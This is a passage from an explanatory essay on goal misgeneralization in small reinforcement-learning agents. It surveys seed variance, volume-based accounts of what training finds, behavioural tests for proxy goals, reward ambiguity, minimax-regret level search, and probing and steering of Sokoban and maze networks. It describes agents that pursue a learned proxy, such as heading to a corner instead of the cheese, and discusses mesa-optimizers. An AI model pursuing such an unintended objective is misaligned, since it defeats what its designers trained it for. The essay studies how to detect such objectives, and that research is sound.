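Some apparent differences between seeds are also noise from a limited set of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a task with paired sentences. For the smaller size, the test error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, which would have been an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger size the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that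 variation was real. Researchers therefore need to rule out this noise before they attribute a difference of about a point to what the networks learned, though the noise is far too small to explain a range of 0 to 66 percent.

The mouse is fairly predictable compared with these language models. Within each setting, different seeds entered the middle stage at about the same time, so a formula with no term for the seed could fit them closely. The seed mattered most in the setting where some runs skipped that stage. One would expect this if the seed matters mainly when two routes are about equally easy for training to take.

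### Sampling networks at random

In principle, one could find a network that fits its training data without gradient descent, by choosing all the parameters at random again and again until the network gets every training example right. Like the Bayesian learner, this procedure takes no route through parameter space, so how often it finds a solution depends only on the volume of parameters that produce it. If gradient descent finds each solution about as often as random sampling does, this volume probably matters more than the route gradient descent takes.

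Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison for small classification tasks with two possible labels. The data included images of digits and clothing, as well as film reviews. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

For each task, they trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks from random starting parameters. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data at which the network got every training example right. They recorded the labels each network gave to a fixed set of test examples and treated two networks as the same solution if all these labels matched. They estimated the probability that gradient descent finds each solution from how often it appeared.

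The probability under random sampling was harder to obtain, because a network that labelled 100 two-class examples at random would get them all right only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Mingard and colleagues therefore estimated it with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that describes infinitely wide random networks exactly and wide finite ones approximately.

The probability of finding a given solution by gradient descent agreed closely with the probability of finding it by random sampling, across several architectures and variants of gradient descent, including Adam. Under random sampling, the probabilities of solutions that fitted the training data perfectly differed by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable solutions were simple and made few test errors. Gradient descent mostly found solutions from this tiny group, and even within it the two probabilities were strongly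 correlated.

Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions take up so much of parameter space, not because of anything special about gradient descent. They also found that the training method has smaller effects. For instance, changing the number of examples per step changed how often Adam found each solution, though changing the learning rate could compensate.

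Each run stopped almost as soon as the network fitted all its training examples, so these were the first solutions that training reached. How often gradient descent reached each solution still closely matched that solution's estimated share of parameter space. On these tasks, the solution that training reaches first is usually also the one with the most volume, so observing only which solution comes first doesn't show which property was responsible.

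This result does not rule out a wrong objective. Networks that send the mouse to the corner may well take up more volume in parameter space than networks that send it to the cheese, in which case random sampling would also tend to produce them. The test examples resembled the training examples, so two networks could agree on all of them and still behave differently elsewhere, as the 100 copies of BERT did. Mingard and colleagues also studied classification, not reinforcement learning, where a network's actions affect which situations it encounters.

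### When the starting point matters

The seed experiments show that the outcome can be a matter of chance. This is consistent with the sampling experiments, which show that the outcome follows from volume, because random sampling also produces different outcomes. If one solution had 70 percent of the low-loss volume and another had 30 percent, about 30 of every 100 sampled networks would use the second. Variation between seeds shows that no single solution dominates. To find out whether volume explains the variation, one would have to compare how often training reaches each solution with that solution's share of the volume.

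The conflict with Brown and Young's results is more serious. Agents that had trained on a blue diamond before training to reach a red cross preferred blue objects and diamonds. There is no reason to expect this preference in networks sampled at random and kept only if they reliably reach a red cross, so the volume of parameters that fit the current task can't explain the agents' behaviour.

The difference probably comes from where training began. Mingard and colleagues started every run from random parameters, so their probabilities are averages over many starting points. Brown and Young started the second stage from a network that already had preferences, and McCoy and colleagues started from a trained BERT. Gradient descent may stay close to such a starting point. If so, only the volume near that point would matter, and earlier training has already determined it.

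How much loss remains also matters. The mouse stopped going to the corner when doing so lost it more than two fifths of the available return, whereas Brown and Young's agents kept old preferences that carried no penalty. So a first solution can persist when nothing in the training data penalises it, and training can replace it when the penalty is large. The claim about small training losses mainly concerns cases in between, where the wrong goal carries a small penalty. In the dish world, for example, whether longer training removed the wrong goal depended on how rare the distinguishing levels were.

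An experiment on these intermediate cases could put the cheese in a random cell in 1 percent of training episodes, and start some runs from random parameters, some from a network that already goes to the corner, and some from one that already goes to the cheese. If all the runs ended with the same policy, the starting point would affect only how long training takes. If the networks that started with a goal kept it, the starting point would also affect the final policy, even though going to the cheese earns slightly more reward.

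## Testing a small model's objective by its behaviour

In the maze experiments, the researchers knew which proxy goal to look for because they had built the mazes around it. Someone who trains a small network for another purpose has to think of the possible proxies first. After that, the test can follow much the same steps as the experiments did:

1. Name the intended goal and every rival goal that would have scored nearly as well in training.
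2. Build situations where these goals call for different behaviour.
3. Confirm that the network is able to do the task in those situations.
4. Score each run against every goal on the list.
5. Repeat the test on networks from different random seeds.
6. Check that each network's choices are consistent enough to count as a preference.

A mouse trained with the cheese in the top-left corner might learn "reach the corner" or "move up or left whenever possible" instead of "reach the cheese". Moving the cheese can distinguish the intended goal from the other two. Telling those two apart requires mazes where the only route to the corner starts by going down or right.

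It is easier to confirm that a network is able to do a task when it can see everything it needs. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a navigation test in which the researchers show a language model from OpenAI the whole grid. When language models could see only part of a grid, even the most advanced ones did badly and often retraced their steps, which made it hard to tell whether a model lacked the ability or was not pursuing the goal.

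Testing several seeds matters because an average can hide what individual networks do. Suppose four of eight networks always go to the cheese and the other four never do. The average success rate is 50 percent, although no network succeeds half the time. Running more mazes on a single network would not reveal this difference between networks.

Brown and Young checked whether each agent's choices were consistent by fitting Elo scores to them. Under Elo scores, the odds multiply, so if a mouse picks cheese over a dish at odds of 4 to 1, and a dish over a key at 4 to 1, it should pick cheese over a key at 16 to 1, or about 94 percent of the time. If it picks cheese over a key only half the time, its choices don't fit any single ranking of the three objects.

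### Forty successes in a hundred trials

Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese away from the corner in 100 random mazes, and the mouse reaches it in 40 of them. Allowing for chance, the true success rate is probably between 31 and 50 percent. This number alone doesn't indicate whether the mouse has the wrong goal, because two very different mice could both produce it:

| Outcome | Mouse A | Mouse B |
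|---|---|---|
| Reached the cheese | 40 | 40 |
| Went to the corner and stayed there | 50 | 5 |
| Wandered until time ran out | 6 | 51 |
| Had no path to the cheese | 4 | 4 |

The mazes with no path to the cheese should come out of the count first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generate their mazes by giving each cell a 25 percent chance of being a wall, and they do not require a path to the cheese. A shortest-path program can identify the impossible mazes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a similar case, a maze that contains no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse whose objective is cheese could behave exactly like one that moves at random. Without the four impossible mazes, both mice succeed in 40 of 96, or about 42 percent.

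Mouse A ended up in the corner in 50 of its 56 remaining failures, which suggests a proxy goal. A mouse that moves at random will also end up in the corner sometimes, so the experimenter should run one in the same mazes for comparison. Mouse B mostly wandered, which suggests incompetence. If most of its 40 successes came in mazes where the cheese was only a few steps away, that would also suggest incompetence.

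The successes need the same scrutiny as the failures. Suppose that in 25 of the 96 solvable mazes the cheese lay on a shortest route to the corner, and mouse A reached it in all 25. Those mazes don't separate the two goals, because a mouse heading for the corner could pass through the cheese on its way. In the other 71 mazes, where the goals conflicted, mouse A reached the cheese 15 times (21 percent), went to the corner 50 times (70 percent) and wandered 6 times.

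To check ability, the experimenter can put the cheese back in the corner without changing the walls. If mouse A succeeds almost every time and mouse B still fails in half the mazes, mouse B has trouble with mazes in general. Mouse A may still be able to find its way only to the corner.

Two further checks help show whether mouse A has the skill to reach displaced cheese. One is to train a new network of the same design with the cheese in random positions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat the return of such networks as the highest to expect, since some of their test mazes are impossible. If the new network does well, a network of this design can learn the task, though mouse A itself may still lack the skill. The other check is to train a copy of mouse A further with displaced cheese. If the copy learns to reach it in far fewer episodes than an untrained network needs, mouse A probably had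 most of the skill already.

### What a clean record leaves open

Now suppose that another mouse reaches the cheese in all of 300 solvable test mazes. If it fails in a share p of such mazes, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a model fails on 1 percent of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is about 4.9 percent. So 300 trials without a failure rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 percent. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

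The limit applies only to mazes from the same source as the test mazes. If the experimenter draws test mazes from a training mixture where the cheese is displaced in one maze out of 100, 300 trials will include about three such mazes. They have a 5 percent chance of including none, so a mouse that always goes to the corner could pass.

Testing only with displaced cheese reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A 13 by 13 maze has 169 cells. If the mouse fails only when the cheese is on one particular cell, 300 trials with random cheese positions have about a 17 percent chance of missing that cell. Some of the mice that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained had blind spots of this kind.

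The open 11 by 11 grid is small enough for the experimenter to test the model in every situation, rather than in a sample of them. This is impossible with random walls, because a 13 by 13 grid has more than 10⁵⁰ possible wall layouts.

### Many rewards behind one policy

Even a complete record of a policy's behaviour would fit more than one objective. In the extreme case, a reward that is always zero makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell raised this problem in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from behaviour).

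Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards various kinds of data would leave open even if there were unlimited data. One way to change a reward R without changing the best policies is to choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the episode is over, and use

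R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the move a takes the mouse from state s to state s′. Suppose the cheese is somewhere in the middle of the grid, and Φ is 1 when the mouse is in the corner and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.98, entering the corner now earns an extra 0.98 and leaving it costs 1. A reward one step later counts for 0.98 as much, so for a mouse that enters and leaves straight away, the two amounts cancel exactly. Staying costs 0.02 per step, which in the long run also cancels the gain from entering. This reward appears to be partly about the corner, yet it ranks all policies exactly as the plain cheese reward does.

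These two rewards have the same best moves in every maze, so no test of an optimal mouse's moves could distinguish them, and there is no need to. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the remaining candidates lead to the same result in the intended use.

The ambiguity matters when the inferred reward is put to a different use. Data from the paths an optimal agent takes barely constrain the reward in situations the agent never visits. The rules of the environment can also change. Suppose that moving right always takes the mouse one cell to the right. Its behaviour then gives no information about the reward for moving right and sliding two cells, because that never happens. If the floor later becomes slippery, that unknown reward affects which moves are best. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the reward can depend on where a move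 ends up, an inferred reward can fit all the original data and still take any value for moves whose effects have changed.

They suggest that data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity, which is a reason to vary the walls and the starting cell as well as the position of the cheese.

### Poor pursuit of one goal or good pursuit of another

These results assume that the experimenter knows how the agent turns its goal into actions, for example that it always acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. They have humans in mind, but the mathematics applies to any fixed policy.

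They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof only needs a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward is. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, the possible readings include these:

- It pursues the corner and is good at it.
- It pursues the cheese but is bad at it, because it goes to the corner whatever it is trying to reach.
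- It tries to avoid the corner and gets every move wrong.
- It pursues nothing and follows a fixed set of moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest reading does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so the reading that the mouse is hopeless at avoiding the corner is about as simple as the reading that it is good at reaching the corner. The reading with no goal at all is among the simplest, because any description of the mouse has to contain enough information to reproduce its moves, and this one contains hardly anything else. These comparisons depend somewhat on the programming language, and parts of the argument are informal.

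Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal requires assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be deduced from behaviour. The check on ability relies on one such assumption, that a mouse which navigates well to one place would also navigate well to another if that were its goal. This seems reasonable for a mouse that finds the corner in every maze. Given that assumption, the mouse is unlikely to be pursuing the cheese but bad at reaching it.

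The assumption is least reliable for weak systems. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese when it is within three cells of it, and otherwise goes to the corner. It might be pursuing the cheese but able to detect it only at short range, or it might be competently pursuing a mixed goal. If it reached the cheese from anywhere, the simple reading that it pursues the cheese would leave no mistakes to explain. When an agent makes many mistakes under every simple goal, the experimenter can attribute each mistake to a lack of skill or to a wrong guess about the goal, and more trials of the same kind will not settle which. Further training might help to tell these explanations apart, but it could also change the goal.

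### Measuring goal-directedness

Weak agents also provide less evidence per trial. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to quantify this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal with some level of skill than by assuming that it acts at random.

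In their example, the cheese is to the left or the right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8. The calculation works as follows:

1. Give the mouse a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. Such a policy goes towards the cheese with probability eᵝ/(eᵝ + e⁻ᵝ), where a larger β means more skill.
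3. Choose the β that best predicts the mouse. The probability is 0.8 when β is log 2.
4. Find the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's moves, which is −0.50, and subtract the same figure for a random policy, which is −0.69.

The result is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two options.

By the same calculation, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 60 percent of the time scores only 0.02. Because these scores measure evidence, an experimenter can use them to work out how many decisions to watch. If the mouse's skill level is already known, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the goal over random movement takes, on average, about 5 decisions from the perfect mouse, 16 from the 80 percent mouse and 150 from the 60 percent mouse.

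The measure gives a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese the same score as one that reliably reaches it. At a junction with the cheese one way and the corner the other, a mouse that picks the corner 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 for both the corner and the cheese. A test between rival goals needs something like the signed version that MacDermott and colleagues mention, which would score this mouse −0.19 for the cheese. They demonstrate their algorithms in small-scale experiments.

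Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. The result depends on how the experimenter describes the agent, the goal and the environment, and a goal can always be made more specific. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or just one of its ingredients. They conclude that such a measure only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

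This objection is weaker against a test that only compares how well each goal on a list predicts the network's next move. If the network's input is a few grids of zeros and ones, "cheese" is just a 1 in a particular grid. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on which goals are listed. If the best goal on the list predicts only slightly better than chance, the list is probably missing something or the network has no stable goal.

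A method by Tom Everitt and colleagues seems better suited to weak agents. The idea is to measure an agent's abilities in controlled tasks, work out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compare the agent's actual behaviour with that. A mouse that could detect only nearby cheese would then not be penalised for missing distant cheese. But measuring ability separately is difficult, because the controlled tasks show what the mouse can do only if it is trying to do them.

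### Searching for the worst cases

So far the experimenter has chosen the test mazes. A program can instead search for mazes where the mouse has high regret. The experimenter doesn't need to name a proxy, because the specified reward is enough to calculate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues build such a search into training.

Ordinary training uses a fixed mixture of levels. The alternative, minimax regret, imagines an adversary that responds to each policy π by choosing the mixture of levels Λ on which its regret G is highest. Training then looks for the policy with the lowest regret against this adversary:

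minimize over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the best possible value, the policy's return in deployment is also within ε of the best possible. The argument is short:

1. The policy can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret anywhere. The best possible value is therefore zero.
2. A policy within ε of this value has a regret of at most ε on every mixture the adversary could choose.
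3. The deployment mixture is one of these.

With ε at 0.02, their theorem about ordinary training allows a loss of more than 0.8 in deployment. Under minimax regret, the loss is at most 0.02, however rare distinguishing situations are in the original mixture. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mixture must satisfy the minimax condition.

The guarantee gets weaker when its assumptions fail. If the adversary only comes within 0.1 of the worst regret, the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.12. The guarantee can also weaken when the policy cannot see the whole level. For example, some mazes might hide the cheese in one of two closed boxes. Every policy has some regret in these mazes, because it is compared with a mouse that knew which box to open. If the adversary's worst mixture consists of such mazes, reducing smaller regrets in other mazes does not improve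 the training objective.

An adversary that minimizes return would choose mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese. Every policy gets zero return in those mazes, so the mouse learns nothing from them. Regret is also zero there, so an adversary that looks for high regret ignores them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice on the mazes with the lowest return, the mice did not become competent in any maze.

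### How the level searches performed

No practical program finds the true worst mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations, both of which store 4,096 levels with high estimated regret.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) spends some of its time drawing new levels from the ordinary generator, estimating the mouse's regret on them without training, and storing the ones with the highest regret. The rest of the time, it trains the mouse on stored levels and updates their regret estimates. ACCEL ("adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") also makes altered copies of the levels it has just trained on. In the main experiments, it made 12 small edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting cell. These edits never moved the cheese out of the corner, so they could produce more levels with displaced cheese only from levels where the cheese was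 already displaced.

Estimating regret requires a value for the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways to get it. The first calculates it exactly, using a program that solves each maze. The second uses the highest return the mouse has ever earned on that level, which a designer could do in worlds where no such program exists.

In the corner world, all the regret-based methods produced mice that went to the cheese when 1 percent of training levels had displaced cheese, a share at which ordinary training had failed. ACCEL with the exact estimate prevented the wrong goal in all three worlds, even at the smallest positive share tested, 0.001 percent. At that share, the generator would supply only about 16 levels with displaced cheese over a whole run in the corner world, so most of the training on such levels must have come from the copies. PLR with the rougher estimate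 was the least robust of these methods. The searches roughly doubled the training time, from about 40 minutes to 80 in the corner world.

In the world of keys and chests, however, ACCEL with the rougher estimate did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated regret. The distinguishing levels there have ten keys and only three chests, so the mouse is unlikely to earn a high return by luck.

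Suppose the best possible return on such a level is 2.9, but the mouse always earns 1.9 because it wastes so much time on keys. Its true regret is 1.0, but its estimated regret is zero because 1.9 is also the highest return it has ever earned there. On an ordinary level where it once earned 2.9 and now earns 2.6, its estimated regret is 0.3, so the search would keep that level and discard the one that could correct the mouse.

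Estimating the best possible return from the agent's own best result misses any mistake that the agent always makes. This is especially likely with weak agents, because they seldom find a much better result by chance. In small worlds, the experimenter can instead calculate the best return directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for keys and chests by checking 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level.

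An experimenter could also run this kind of search on a finished network without training it further. The stored levels would be those where the network failed worst, and watching the mouse in them might suggest a proxy that nobody had listed. But a level can have high regret because the mouse got lost in a difficult maze, so each one still needs the checks on ability. The experiments with PLR and ACCEL measured whether training on high-regret levels produces better policies, so they give only indirect evidence of how well the search would work as a test.

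### Proxies that nobody has thought of

A search for high regret can expose an unnamed proxy only if it can generate situations where pursuing that proxy goes wrong. When the generator in the corner world always put the cheese in the corner, and edits changed only the walls and the starting cell, ACCEL never encountered cheese anywhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried edits that could move the cheese anywhere, and these prevented the wrong goal even when the generator always put the cheese in the corner.

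In that case, the designers knew that the position of the cheese mattered. Suppose instead that every maze is drawn in colour, the cheese is always the only yellow object, and the mouse has learned to go to anything yellow. If the generator can vary the walls and positions but not the colours, the mouse has no regret in any maze the generator can produce. It satisfies the minimax condition and would also pass any number of random trials. The guarantee covers only mixtures of levels that the designers included in the space, so it doesn't cover a maze with a yellow key, where the mouse could go to the key instead of the cheese.

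The experimenter can widen the space by varying every input the network receives, even those that seem irrelevant. This is more practical for a small network, which may have only a handful of input grids. The experimenter can clear each grid in turn, or fill it at random, and see whether the mouse moves differently. Some of these inputs would never occur in a real maze, but they can still suggest goals to add to the list.

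Testing the mouse in mazes without cheese can suggest another goal it may be pursuing. If it walks straight to the corner in maze after maze, something other than cheese is steering it, and the experimenter can then test reaching the corner as a rival goal in mazes that do contain cheese. The mazes without cheese can't show that the mouse fails to pursue cheese, because no behaviour in them is better than any other at reaching it.

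If no situation available before deployment separates the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues think other assumptions may be necessary. They point to work by Tu Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, though asking has a drawback. This would help with the yellow key only if the detector flagged the key as unfamiliar, which it might not do if the rest of the maze looked ordinary.

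## Looking for the objective inside a small network

When no available maze separates two goals, an experimenter can still read every intermediate number the network computes. These numbers, called activations, change with the input, unlike the network's parameters. In networks that process images or grids, activations come in channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze, so a channel might have a high value wherever the cheese is.

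### Why reading information out is not enough

An internal check on a goal has to establish three things:

- Some part of the network represents the goal, for example by tracking where the cheese is.
- The agent's behaviour depends on that part.
- Changing that part sends the agent somewhere predictable and doesn't just make it fail.

Researchers often look for a representation with a probe, a simple function trained to predict some fact about the situation from the network's activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that keeping the function simple avoids trivial results. A complicated probe might compute the answer itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

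Even a simple probe can mislead. The mouse's input includes the cheese's position, and the first layers may pass it along whether or not later layers use it. A probe on those layers could then find the cheese's position even if the network always heads for the corner. If the experimenter also trained the probe only on mazes with the cheese in the top left corner, it could be right on all of them by always outputting "top left".

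The same caution applies to larger systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes probes that read the positions of the agent and the goal from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it solved grid mazes. The probes were exactly right less often on larger grids, but their average distance error stayed limited. This is evidence that the model represents the positions, but a separate test is needed to show that its moves depend on them.

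The usual test is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that the edit must change the targeted information without corrupting the rest. If editing the activations for the cheese's position makes the mouse walk into walls, the edit may only have damaged the network.

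Some of the clearest measurements of the gap between reading and using come from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The reward is 1 point for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing, minus 0.1 per step.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.29-million-parameter network to play Sokoban. They fitted probes to predict what the agent would do later, then edited the activations to change what each probe predicted. They scored predictions with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score out of 100.

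| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the agent's action to match |
|---|---|---|
| Which way a box will move from a given square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Which way the agent will move from a given square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's moves, yet edits based on either rarely changed what the agent did. Only the probe for box movements gave much control. Some edits based on it failed because the agent avoided pushes that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if it could produce at least one alternative direction that didn't leave a box stuck, the success rate rose to 82.5 percent for box movements and 20.7 percent for the agent's moves.

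A failed edit is also only weak evidence that the network ignores the edited information. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box, target or agent was, so activations for other squares still contained the old plan. A later study of the same network raised the success rate for the agent's moves from 20.7 to 53.2 percent by editing different activations.

### Plans inside Sokoban agents

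The Sokoban network is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of how moves change the puzzle. It runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network of this design had nevertheless learned to plan.

For each square, they first looked for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Their probes had only 160 parameters each and read the activations for a single square. These probes did far better than probes that read the puzzle itself, so the network must have already computed much of the plan.

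They then watched the plans form. The network extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate during the wait.

Finally, they tried to make the agent carry out a worse plan. They built two types of level, each with a short route and a long one, and used rotations and reflections to get 200 of each type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for a suitable direction at the start of the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with patterns of the same size from untrained probes.

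| Edit, with the layer edited | Took the long route, trained probe | Took the long route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, first layer | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's own route, third layer | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, first layer | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Route of a box, third layer | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison matters because meaningless patterns redirected the agent's own route about 30 percent of the time, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Their effect also varied greatly between patterns. The trained probes did much better than these patterns in the third layer, but the difference was fairly small for boxes in the first layer.

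In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes by inspecting all 96 channels of the network's memory by hand. They found 59 that mark routes, such as the squares from which a box will move right. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

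They also traced how the parameters build a plan:

1. The network marks the squares next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends each route by a few squares at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

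They tested this account by making the parameters that extend routes 1.4 times as large. The network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, then solved a 40 by 40 level. In simpler checks, they found the same kinds of mechanism in four networks trained from other random seeds.

This is an unusually complete account of how a trained agent chooses its actions, and it shows that the network's criterion differs from its reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the activations that mark a route contain no information about its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because it extends each route from both ends, and the extensions meet sooner on a shorter route. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

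Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the reward. It is debatable whether the network meets the 2019 definition, which requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective. In the 2024 study, a team that included several of the same researchers looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The route activations might represent such a value, or they might just serve to connect boxes to targets.

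The agent's preference for short routes results from how quickly routes join up, and is not represented anywhere in the activations. An experimenter looking for a wrong goal might probe the route channels for route length, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that the agent has no preference for short routes.

### The maze network that went to the corner

The Sokoban agents had learned roughly what their designers wanted, but *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of an agent that had not. Langosco and colleagues had trained this agent to reach cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese within a 5 by 5 region in the top-right corner. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and takes a small colour image of the maze as input.

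Mini and colleagues first measured the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner. In each maze, they found the square where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so it was not simply seeking the corner. Using three distances, they could predict its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese".

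One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps along the path. Straight-line distance shouldn't matter to a mouse that considers only path length. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it, and they describe the network as having several goals that depend on context.

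They then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations. They picked out 11 channels by eye that had high values at the position of the cheese. To test whether the mouse's choices depended on these channels, they replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a different maze. The most probable move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in that different maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

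The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, though the 11 percent shows that they also carry something else.

Next, they tried to redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In other mazes it ignored the edit, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese. It was harder to steer the mouse to places far from its usual path to the corner.

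They measured this control by taking the geometric average of the mouse's probability of making the right move at each step of the direct path to a target. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all targets was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. These are per-step figures, not rates of reaching the target. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3 percent of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

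Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the mouse more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to.

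These results satisfy all three requirements for the cheese, though control was only partial. However, the channels may represent where the cheese is rather than a goal of reaching it. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. An edit that moves the apparent cheese works much like moving the real cheese, so it shows that the mouse responds to cheese but not why.

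The evidence is weaker for the corner, the wrong goal. Mini and colleagues found no channels for it. Subtracting the corner vector had no effect, so there is little sign that they had located what sends the mouse there. A tendency to go up and right may not require the network to represent a place. The researchers also already knew from the mouse's behaviour that it favoured the corner, so they did not discover the wrong goal by looking inside the network.

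No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have recovered, from parameters alone, the goal of an agent known to have misgeneralized. The Sokoban work comes closest in method, but its agents were not known to have a wrong goal.

### Measuring the complexity of one part

All these studies began with a guess about what the network might represent. Singular learning theory offers measurements that don't need one. One of these, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex a solution is. Researchers normally measure it for a whole network, but they can also measure it for one part.

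*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) refines the coefficient in two ways. One refinement varies only the parameters of a single component. The other measures the loss on a dataset other than the training set. The study applied both to small language models made of attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. The coefficients of different heads followed similar curves early in training, but the curves later separated, with a distinctive pattern for each type of head.

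Suppose two mice have trained only with the cheese in the corner, and both always walk straight to it. One locates the cheese and follows it, while the other goes to the corner regardless of where the cheese is. Their policies are identical in all 120 training situations. An experimenter could take a random walk through the parameters of the layer that would detect cheese. In the first mouse, small changes to this layer might raise the average regret by 0.03, which gives an estimated coefficient of 30 if the multiplier k is 1,000. In the second, they might raise it by 0.001, which gives a coefficient of 1. The experimenter could then tell that the two mice work differently.

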